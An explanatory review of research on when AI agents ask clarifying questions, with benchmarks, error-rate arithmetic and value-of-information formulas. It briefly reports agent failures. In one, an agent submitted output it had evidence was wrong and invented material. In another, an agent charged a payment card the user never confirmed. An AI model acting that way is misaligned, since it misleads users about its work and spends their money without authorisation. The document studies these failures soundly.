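# Over-asking and under-asking by AI agents given incomplete requests

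## What it means to ask too much or too little

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, reading files, running programs and filling in forms until it judges the task finished. Users often leave something out of their requests, and the agent can then either ask them about it or guess. It asks too much when it asks a question the request already answered, and too little when it guesses at something only the user could have told it.

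In one forecasting task, a user gives a coding agent a table of hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme (weather, season, bikes rented) and asks it to "predict count". The target is clear because both the table and the sample output have a column named `count`. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) created an incomplete version of this task. It renamed the column `val_1`, added an artificial column `val_2` with the same distribution of values, removed the telling names from the other columns, and changed the request to "predict value". Two columns now fit the request, and nothing in the files shows which one the user means. In a run where it could not ask questions but could flag the doubt, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, took the two columns for casual and registered riders and forecast their sum, although `val_1` was already the total.

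Crossing what the request needs with what the agent does gives four outcomes.

| | The agent asks | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete request** ("predict count") | Needless question: over-asking | Justified decision to proceed |
| **Incomplete request** ("predict value") | Needed question | Guess: under-asking |

The bottom right cell includes lucky guesses. An agent that correctly guesses `val_1` has still under-asked, because it had no grounds for the choice.

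### The basic terms

A request is incomplete when information the agent needs to do what the user wants is missing or open to several readings. Many papers call such requests "underspecified". A task is complete when the request and the agent's files and tools together contain all the information it needs. A clarifying question explicitly asks the user for information or a choice that the task needs. Double-checking its own work or reading another file doesn't count as the agent asking.

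Researchers separate ambiguity from missing information, but they define the two differently. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous when it has several valid readings, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer, and "underspecified" only when nobody could fulfil it without a further fact. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat both as underspecification. One of their tasks asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, while the version with missing information names the file but no deliverable. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) add contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that then names southern ones.

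Missing information and ambiguity can overlap. Pu and colleagues classify "List top customers" as missing information because it lacks a criterion, but that also leaves it open to several readings, such as by revenue or by number of orders. The distinction still has some practical importance. In *AM-Bench*, agents met every requirement in 76.5% of runs on complete tasks, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal, and 12.5% with a missing goal. Agents received no replies to their questions in those runs, so the figures measure how much an unfilled gap hurts performance rather than how well agents ask. Ambiguity may, however, be harder to notice than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely may let them see that something is missing.

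The software around a model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, context and tools and runs the actions it proposes. The same model can ask more questions in one harness than in another, so an error rate describes the model and harness together. The harness often includes an ask tool, a function the agent can call to ask the user a question, just as it calls other functions to open a file or run a query.

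In most tests, a simulated user answers the agent's questions. This is a language model or fixed program that has the missing information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a full bug report and had it act as the user. It answered only from the report, and otherwise replied that it did not have that information. Trinh and colleagues built a stricter simulated user, which compares each question with a register of known gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Simulated users like these never get tired or annoyed, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real people.

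### Why an ask rate alone says nothing

The ask rate is the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one question. It is the easiest number to collect, and taken by itself it carries no information about whether the agent asks well. For that one needs two error rates with different denominators:

- The over-asking rate is the share of tasks needing no question on which the agent asks anyway (the false positive rate).
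- The under-asking rate is the share of tasks needing a question on which the agent does not ask (the false negative rate).

Both presuppose that somebody has ruled, task by task, on whether a question is needed, and evaluators do dispute such rulings.

Suppose two agents each work through the same 100 tasks, 50 complete and 50 incomplete, and each asks on 50 of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
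| Asks on incomplete tasks | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Asks on complete tasks | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Ask rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Under-asking rate | 5/50 = 10% | 25/50 = 50% |
| Over-asking rate | 5/50 = 10% | 25/50 = 50% |

Agent A usually asks when it should. Agent B might as well toss a coin. The ask rate cannot separate them, and a line of algebra shows how little it pins down. Write *p* for the share of incomplete tasks, *u* for the under-asking rate and *o* for the over-asking rate. Then

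ask rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

With *p* at one half and an ask rate of one half, this reduces to *o* = *u*. A reader who sees a 50% ask rate on such a set can therefore conclude only that the two error rates are equal. Both could be zero, or both could be 100%, in which case the agent asks on exactly the wrong tasks.

An agent's ask rate also changes with the share of incomplete tasks, even if its behavior stays the same. If only 10 of 100 tasks are incomplete and Agent A's error rates stay at 10%, it asks on 9 of those 10 and on 9 of the other 90. Its ask rate falls from 50% to 18%, and half of its questions are now unnecessary.

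Published results contain a pair much like A and B. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents real bug reports, at random either in full or as a summary with most of the detail removed, and recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. Claude Sonnet 4, under a prompt stressing that questions were critical to success, over-asked on 3% of the full reports and under-asked on 18% of the summaries. Llama 3.1 70B, under a neutral prompt, over-asked on 46% and under-asked on 57%. If the two kinds of report were equally common, which fits the accuracy figures in the paper, their ask rates work out at roughly 43% and 45%. Llama in fact asked slightly more often about the complete reports than about the gutted ones. (The prompts differ, so this is no fair contest between the models. It only shows how much a shared ask rate can hide.)

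Either error rate is also not much use alone, because it can make a model that always asks or never asks seem to have good judgment. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts in that experiment, so its over-asking rate was 0% and its under-asking rate was 100%. In *Ambig-DS*, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every task, complete or not, when told simply that it could ask one question or write "NONE".

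"Did not ask" also covers two different behaviors. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which deals with agents that write research reports, distinguishes them. In one, the agent notices the gap, states an assumption and goes ahead. In the other, it shows no sign of noticing. A user who reads "I assumed you meant revenue" can object, but only after the agent has done the work. Both behaviors count as under-asking when the task needed a question, but they are different faults and probably need different fixes.

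### What calibration means here

Papers on this subject often call an agent that asks at the right times "calibrated". In forecasting, where the word has an older meaning, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibrated asking concerns behaviour rather than stated probabilities. The agent should ask when the task needs the question and the answer is worth the interruption.

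Stoisser and colleagues give the simplest definition. Their well-calibrated agent asks if and only if the task still has more than one possible reading given both the prompt and the data, and otherwise proceeds. Pu and colleagues add the drawbacks of asking, which this rule leaves out. A question interrupts a person, delays the work, and erodes trust if it happens too often, so their ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks.

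An agent could state perfectly accurate probabilities and still ask badly. If it is 60% sure which of two names the user would prefer for a temporary file, it has no reason to ask, even if that estimate is accurate. If it is 95% sure which of two databases the user wants deleted, it should ask. The decision depends on whether the answer could change the action and how much is at stake. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking about their favourite airline would teach the agent something about the user without helping it choose.

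An agent can also recognise a gap and fail to ask about it within a single run. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures in which Claude Opus 4.6, with an ask tool available, had pursued the wrong objective or invented material on database tasks. In 40% of them, the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. The percentage is rough because the sample is small and a language model classified the failures. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that good self-knowledge guarantees good asking.

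### From answering questions to taking actions

The problem is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and a program share control of a task, and to the study of the value of information, which is the expected improvement in outcome from learning an answer before acting.

Research on clarifying questions for language models began with question answering. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, collected ambiguous questions on general topics, and ClariQ, from the same year, covered clarifying questions in conversation. CLAM, a 2022 method, was designed to have the model ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous and simply answer the rest. Pu and colleagues point out that a clarifying question adds almost no burden in exchanges this short.

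Researchers then extended the problem to models that call tools, where an instruction may lack an argument that the tool needs, and later to agents that work for many steps in a codebase or an office system. In these settings, a bad guess can do more than produce a bad sentence. In *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026), the model HY4 charged a purchase to a payment card that the user had never confirmed. The gap also may not be visible in the request. Trinh and colleagues hid several gaps in each of their tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description and the ask tool.

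Standard benchmarks for agents give the agent a complete task and score the result. A complete task needs no questions, so an agent that never asks any loses no points. Adding incomplete tasks while still scoring only the result does not fix this, because a guess that happens to be right earns full marks. In *Ambig-DS*, Gemini 3 Flash forecast the intended column on 43% of the incomplete tasks and the wrong one on another 43%, about what one would expect from guessing between two columns.

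Xu and colleagues measured such luck. Besides ordinary passes, they counted "grounded" passes, in which the agent had obtained the facts that the answer depends on, from the files or from the user. On the easier of their two sets of tasks, 22.7% of the successes under imperfect instructions were ungrounded. This includes agents that skipped a file they should have read, so it isn't purely a measure of missing questions. Counting only grounded passes can greatly change how models compare. On the 23 easier tasks with the least information missing, OpenAI's Astra passed 19 and Kimi K3 passed 18, but all 19 of Astra's passes were grounded, compared with 12 of Kimi's. Astra had requested about one fact per attempt on these tasks and Kimi about half a fact.

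Scoring only the result also hides over-asking. In one complete task in the same benchmark, Kimi K3 asked for the confirmed delivery address even though the file gave it, and the run still passed. Astra's readiness to ask also led it to ask unnecessarily. On complete tasks it requested an average of 0.2 facts per attempt, while every other model's average rounded to zero.

Trinh and colleagues sort agents by whether they ask and whether they succeed, and they describe an agent that succeeds without asking as having "got lucky". That description fits their benchmark, where every task has gaps that the agent can't fill by itself. When a task is complete, though, the user wants the agent to succeed without asking. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to know before the agent starts whether the task requires asking.

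## When a question is worth its cost

Almost every request leaves something open, and nobody wants to be asked about every gap. An agent can use a simple formula to decide which gaps are worth asking about, weighing the harm from a wrong guess against the burden the question would place on the user.

### The threshold for a single question

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. The error cost *L* is the rework or harm that a wrong guess causes, and the question cost *c* is the time, attention and delay that one question imposes on the user. Users don't always have a good answer, so let *r* be the probability that the reply is useful and settles the matter. If it doesn't, the agent falls back on its guess.

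An agent that guesses has an expected cost of *pL*. An agent that asks pays *c* for certain, and it still pays *L* if the reply is useless and its guess is wrong. Asking is cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *prL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

If a wrong guess causes 60 minutes of rework, a question takes 3 minutes, and the user always gives a useful answer, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above a threshold of 3/60 = 0.05. An agent that is 90% sure should ask, because guessing loses 6 minutes on average and asking takes 3. An agent that is 98% sure should go ahead, because guessing loses only 1.2 minutes on average. If half of the replies are useless, the threshold doubles to 0.10.

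The threshold falls sharply as the stakes rise, as the earlier examples of the temporary file and the two databases show. If a badly named file takes one minute to fix, the threshold is 3, which no probability can reach, so the agent should never ask. If deleting the wrong database takes 40 hours to fix, the threshold is about 0.001. In the bicycle task with two identical-looking columns, *p* is one half, so a 3-minute question is worth asking if a wrong forecast would waste more than 6 minutes.

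The formula assumes that a bad reply does no harm. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalized agents, assumes instead that the agent acts on whatever answer it gets, and that the answer is wrong with some fixed probability. That probability is added to the threshold, so wrong answers weaken the case for asking far more than useless ones. In the example, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.15 if one reply in ten is wrong, but only to 0.056 if one in ten is useless, such as "I don't know."

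### Several readings and several questions

Requests often have more than two readings, and the agent can choose among several questions. The value of information covers this case. Let *b*(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possible intention θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the payoff of action *a* if θ is what the user wants. Acting at once is worth

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

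A question *q* can bring several replies *y*, and each reply would change the agent's probabilities to some new set *b*<sub>*y*</sub>. The value of the question is the average worth of acting after the reply, minus the worth of acting now:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*) *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*).

The agent should ask the question with the largest VoI(*q*) − *c*, if that difference is positive. When there is only one possible question and it resolves everything with probability *r*, VoI is *prL* and this rule reduces to the earlier one.

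Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on last quarter's sales. The agent estimates a 50% chance that the user means the calendar quarter, a 30% chance that they mean the fiscal quarter and a 20% chance that they mean the last ninety days. A wrong choice wastes 60 minutes. If the agent didn't ask, it would choose the calendar quarter and waste 30 minutes on average.

| Question | Expected loss after the reply | Value of the question |
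|---|---|---|
| "Which of the three do you mean?" | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| "Do you mean the last ninety days?" | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| "Is this for the finance team?" | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |

The last row assumes that a yes would make the fiscal quarter somewhat more likely, but still less likely than the calendar quarter. The agent would learn something but still build the same report, so the question is worth nothing.

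### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate these quantities as it went along. The method starts from a list of possible intentions and a payoff for each action. Each turn then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to every intention on the list.
2. It writes a few closed questions (five yes/no questions in the guessing tasks), which keeps the number of possible replies small.
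3. For each question, it goes through the intentions and predicts how a user with that intention would reply. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each reply.
4. For each possible reply, the program adds the question and the imagined reply to the conversation, and the model gives its probabilities afresh. The program works out the payoff of the best action under them.
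5. The program averages these payoffs over the replies, then subtracts the payoff of acting now and the cost *c*. If the best question comes out above zero, the agent asks it and returns to step 1 with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

Step 4 uses a fresh judgment instead of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a question unrelated to the task has zero value, but a model whose confidence rises whenever the conversation gets longer could assign it a positive value. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop when no single question is worth asking, even if two together would be.

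Dong and colleagues tested it on four tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1. In a medical task built from real doctor-patient conversations, it had to pick one of 15 diseases for a payoff of 10. In a flight task, it saw a user's five earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth task, online shopping, the researchers cut details such as size and colour from the request.

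They compared the method with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a fixed threshold of 50%, 70% or 90%. Under the earlier formula, each fixed threshold is right for only one value of *c*/(*rL*), which is 0.10 for the 90% threshold.

In one animal game, the agent was 55% confident after eight questions, and another question was worth no more than its cost of 0.05, so it stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca. The 90% rule would have continued to question 17. In one medical case, the 90% rule would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease. Another question was still worth 0.70 at that point, because the reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times that for a correct animal guess, so the agent asked four more and got the diagnosis right.

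The overall results are good but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests, which is that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The paper merges the animal and medical tasks into one score, which, judging from its arithmetic, adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis for a maximum of 20. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold 11.49, but always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. At a cost of 0.05, the method led with 9.07, ahead of 8.30 for ten fixed questions. It also led on the flight task at both costs. On the shopping task at 0.05, never asking scored slightly higher than the method (0.54 against 0.52).

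Dong and colleagues then varied the cost further for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the merged task.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The exact margins deserve little weight, because the paper's fuller results give the method 7.38 rather than 8.64 at the lowest cost. The bottom row matters more, because there the agent did worse than one that never asks. Except by chance, that should not happen to an agent with accurate estimates, since it can always act at once. This agent kept asking questions that were worth less than their cost of 0.20. In the animal game, a fivefold increase in the stated cost cut GPT-4.1's questions only from 11.80 to 11.46 per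 game. Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but someone still has to supply *c* and the payoffs.

An adapted version of the method did poorly in customer service. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks with simulated users. The adapted version asked a question when the expected information about the user's needs exceeded a cost threshold. It earned less task reward than asking without any limit (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and took no less of the user's attention. Because it counts information even when that information wouldn't change the action, as in the finance-team question above, the result is weak evidence against the full method. But it suggests that an approximation can lose most of the benefit.

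### When to ask

The rule so far doesn't account for time. As an agent works, *p* may fall because the agent finds a file that settles the matter. Meanwhile, *L* grows because there is more work to throw away and a late answer can repair less of it.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how fast an answer loses its value in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They used 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, covering three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work on a simulated company's systems) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). They switched off the agent's tool for asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This separates the value of the answer from the agent's skill at noticing that information is missing.

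The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model needed on average when given the complete request. For comparison, the agents were also tested in two other conditions, one with the complete request from the start and one where the missing information was never supplied. The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the request didn't say what to deliver, "input" means it didn't say which data to use, and "constraint" means it left out a rule or limit.

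| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
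| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that is missing the goal needs to be told it early. A clarification 30% of the way through the task gave about a quarter of the benefit of one at 10%. In one task the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON when they weren't told which format to use. When told halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of three models had to discard several steps. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs do less harm at the start, and clarifying them loses value more slowly, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customers can find it by searching the database.

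Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but their code-repair results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. When the missing information was a goal, input or constraint, providing it even 90% of the way through the task raised scores by 12 to 25 percentage points over never providing it. Each result is based on only 18 to 31 pairs of task and model, which explains oddities such as scores above those for the complete request. TheAgentCompany provides little further evidence, since agents solved at most 29% of its tasks even with complete requests. The safest reading is that earlier answers are better and that how much a delay hurts depends heavily on the kind of task.

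Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in runs with the complete request rose from zero with a message at 10% to 21.7% with one at 90%. (This overstates the waste, because some of those actions were useful exploration.)

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models the ask tool on incomplete TheAgentCompany tasks, for 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool, although the paper treats the results as natural behaviour. This makes it more striking that Gemini never asked. The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the 52% figure cannot establish that. Every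 request was incomplete, so the 48% of sessions in which GPT-5.2 didn't ask look more like under-asking, except where it could have managed without the missing detail.

Asking at once isn't always right either, because the agent may be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search records, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the model, having other work can make it better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while the agent works, whereas a search would take up the agent's own time. For example, a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time should ask the manager if it still has prices to compute, and compute them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should check earlier orders first. With one setting of the model's parameters, including an even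 chance that the records held the answer, one extra unit of work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 0.50 to 0.75.

### What makes up the cost of a question

The 3 minutes in the worked example combined several things that Wang and colleagues count separately: notifying the person, the time the answer takes, and every period the task stays unfinished. The notification can be the largest part. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites findings that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Adding 12 minutes of recovery to the example raises *c* to 15 and the threshold from 0.05 to 0.25. Adding 45 minutes instead raises the threshold to 0.80, so the agent should guess unless its guess is more than 80% likely to be wrong. A user who is already watching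 the agent work needs hardly any time to recover, so *c* depends on what the user is doing, and it is higher when the agent has been told that the user is busy.

The content of a question matters too. Zhang and colleagues measure the burden of an agent's questions by counting one point for each, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model assigns the extra points. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Question length in words predicted their choice barely better than chance (57%), while the judged value of the questions predicted it almost as well as the full measure. In this small sample, pointless questions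 tired people more than long ones did.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) calculates the cost of reading and writing differently. Users state how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and the cost is zero until a message exceeds that number. Neither scheme measures cost in minutes, which an evaluator could compare with the time spent on rework.

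Zhang and colleagues compare policies without knowing how much a user values their attention, by calculating how much reward per unit of attention would make the user indifferent between two policies. Limiting agents to three questions per task reduced the use of attention by 36% and lowered reward by 2.8 points out of 100. The questions beyond the limit had therefore earned about 1.8 points per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than that to save one unit should prefer the limit, and anyone else should let the agent ask freely. This break-even value depends on the model, because GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention from their questions as any of the other six models.

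The effect on trust is harder to estimate. Pu and colleagues warn that frequent questions erode it, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different danger, that people correct fewer of an assistant's errors after it has asked them questions. In its experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered directly or first asked two questions. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement that the participant had been given. People who had been asked questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing (55 seconds against 81) and reported more satisfaction, though their trust in the assistant did not measurably differ. They were especially likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

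A question can therefore do harm that the user doesn't notice. If one answer in ten contained some other error, and missing it wasted an hour, the extra 13 percentage points of acceptance would add about 0.8 minutes to *c*. This is small compared with 3 minutes, but it grows with the error rate and the stakes. The participants had no real stake in the decisions. The questions also made the answers more personal, so it's unclear from the experiment whether the asking or the personalization made participants less careful.

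### Costs that do not add up

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Suppose the 3 minutes consist of 2 for the interruption and 1 for reading and answering. Four questions sent separately take 12 minutes, but in one message they take 6. A question worth 2 minutes is then worth adding to a message the agent will send anyway, but not worth sending alone. Bundling has limits because a message with several questions is harder to answer, and Zhang and colleagues' measure of reading effort penalizes such messages.

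It is harder to calculate whether a question is worth asking when several agents work for one person, because each question delays the others. In Wang and colleagues' model, if two agents can do nothing more without an answer and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. Neither agent would see this delay by looking only at its own task.

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score computed from each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is more urgent than task B, but a search will probably settle A and probably fail for B. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can settle, they should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave them free for C.

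The proposed method solves every pair of tasks exactly and uses the results to estimate the cost of the whole set. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible on average, and 18% to 31% lower than the costs of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system has the correct probability of success for each search.

### When the agent misjudges its own chances

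All of these rules need a probability, and agents tend to be overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of eliciting an agent's confidence and found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate under all three. In the worked example, an agent that claims to be 97% sure would go ahead without asking. If it is right only 80% of the time, it loses 12 minutes on average to avoid a 3-minute question. The confidence figures in the paper still helped to rank cases from more to less certain, so a correction might make them usable.

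Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried such a correction in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, state its confidence on factual questions, then fitted a curve that converts its stated confidence into how often it was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. They then put the corrected probability into the agent's prompt and left the decision to the model.

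Their cleanest test is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can open its chosen box at once or check a box first, but each check shrinks the prize by a known factor. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was told each box's probability of holding the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't. With reasoning before answering switched off, the figure was only 20%. So the model could weigh the loss from checking against the odds when it was given the probabilities and allowed to reason.

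The gains on more realistic tasks were much smaller. When the agent had to decide whether to look up a fact before answering, the corrected probabilities raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a file-reading task, the agent could test its assumptions about a file's format before running code. Ding and colleagues trained it with estimates of the likely format, then replaced these with worse ones. Confidently wrong estimates cut the reward from 0.269 to 0.203, below the 0.251 it got with estimates that gave every format the same probability.

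Better probability estimates may not be enough, either. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 percentage points, but the rate at which they committed to an answer moved by 48, so an evaluator who checked only the probabilities would have missed the change in behavior.

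Ding and colleagues tested lookups and code checks, not questions to users. They could fit their correction curve because factual questions have known answers. Fitting one for guesses about what users want would require a set of requests with a record of what each user meant.

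## Deciding which tasks call for a question

Evaluators can assign a task's ambiguity label, which records whether the task needs a question, in several ways. They can remove a detail from a complete request and assume that the agent now has to ask for it. They can have people judge each request, or run agents on the incomplete version and see whether they fail. For some tasks, they can compute how much the missing fact changes the best decision. Most benchmarks mix these methods, and the choice of method can change whether the same agent looks careful or careless.

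### Removing a detail

Labelling by construction takes the least effort. The evaluator removes one detail from a complete task, or makes it vague, and labels the new version as needing a question. The evaluator then knows exactly what is missing, has the answer ready for a simulated user and can keep the original scoring. Huang and colleagues built *AM-Bench* this way from 48 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft 288 incomplete variants, six for each task, which the researchers reviewed.

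An agent may not need a detail that has been deleted from a request, however. In one task that Pu and colleagues adapted, the user wants the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The incomplete version drops the instruction to calculate but keeps the two columns. The agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform, though most people could work that out from the column heading.

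Deleting information from a request can also leave no sign that anything is missing. Some *AM-Bench* variants leave out or blur a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain material, but agents are still scored on whether they follow it. Agents finished the work in these variants almost as often as with the complete request (2.1 percentage points less), but respected the constraints 73 points less often. An agent with no hint of a ban has little reason to ask about one, unless the material itself looks sensitive, so it would be harsh to count every such run as under-asking.

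Stoisser and colleagues guard against these problems with a checklist, which both a language model and a human reviewer apply to every variant:

- The edited task has at least two reasonable readings.
- Those readings stay plausible after a look at the data as well as the request.
- Choosing between them changes something a competent solver would do.
- The edit removes nothing else.

They also tried to keep the data from giving the answer away. In the tasks with two candidate columns, they made the artificial column by reordering the real column's values, and they added noise so that a standard model would predict both about equally well. The difference in predictability was at most 0.02 in 29 of the 51 tasks, but it stayed above 0.10 in seven, where an agent might still find a hint.

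### Running agents without the detail

Pu and colleagues use trials to label tasks. In their pipeline, Gemini 3 Flash splits a complete request into pieces of information and scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. Criticality measures how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The name of an output file scores 0 for guessability because somebody has to tell the agent what it is. An input file scores 0.5 because the agent might find it by listing the folder. The pipeline ranks the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability) and removes one or two.

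These scores only select candidates. The label is based on three attempts by an agent to complete the request without the missing information. Each attempt ends in a terminal state, the list of checkpoints it passed and failed.

| Class | Successful attempts | Different terminal states | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any number | The agent always fails without the information |
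| Divergent | At least one | More than one | The result varies from attempt to attempt |
| Benign | At least one | One | The agent succeeds every time |
| New task | None | One | The agent always gives the same answer, which fits the request as now worded |

Removing details from a request can create a new task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users. A new task also meets the definition of outcome-critical, so a language model has to separate new tasks from other outcome-critical variants by judging whether all attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer fulfils the shortened request. Pu and colleagues discard new tasks because they have no missing information for an agent to notice.

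The final collection has 285 variants.

| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
| All | 121 | 94 | 70 | 285 |

The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often a missing detail matters in practice. Variants where every labelling run failed make up less than half of the collection, which matters when interpreting an ask rate for the whole collection.

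Trials have an advantage over construction because the label depends on what happens when an agent does the work. They would probably show that the missing payroll instruction is harmless. But three attempts are very few. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and the agent picks one at random each time. It will fail all three attempts with probability 1/8 and succeed in all three with probability 1/8, so a quarter of such tasks will be labeled outcome-critical or benign, although all are equally ambiguous. An agent with a fixed habit causes a worse problem. If it always writes JSON when the request names no format, the missing format will be labeled benign when the user wants JSON and outcome-critical when the user wants CSV.

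The published results include a near-repeat of the labelling for tasks from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash produced the runs used to label these tasks, and later made three new attempts at each variant without being able to ask questions. It solved only 36% of the divergent variants, although by definition it had solved each of them at least once before. Unless the setup changed between the two rounds, almost two-thirds of these variants would not have been labelled divergent a second time.

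An agent can also fail because the task is too hard. On the outcome-critical variants from TheAgentCompany, models solved only 45% to 63% of the tasks even with the complete request, so many of their failures on the incomplete requests may have little to do with the missing detail. This is much less of a problem on MCP-Atlas, where models solved at least 87% of the tasks with the complete request.

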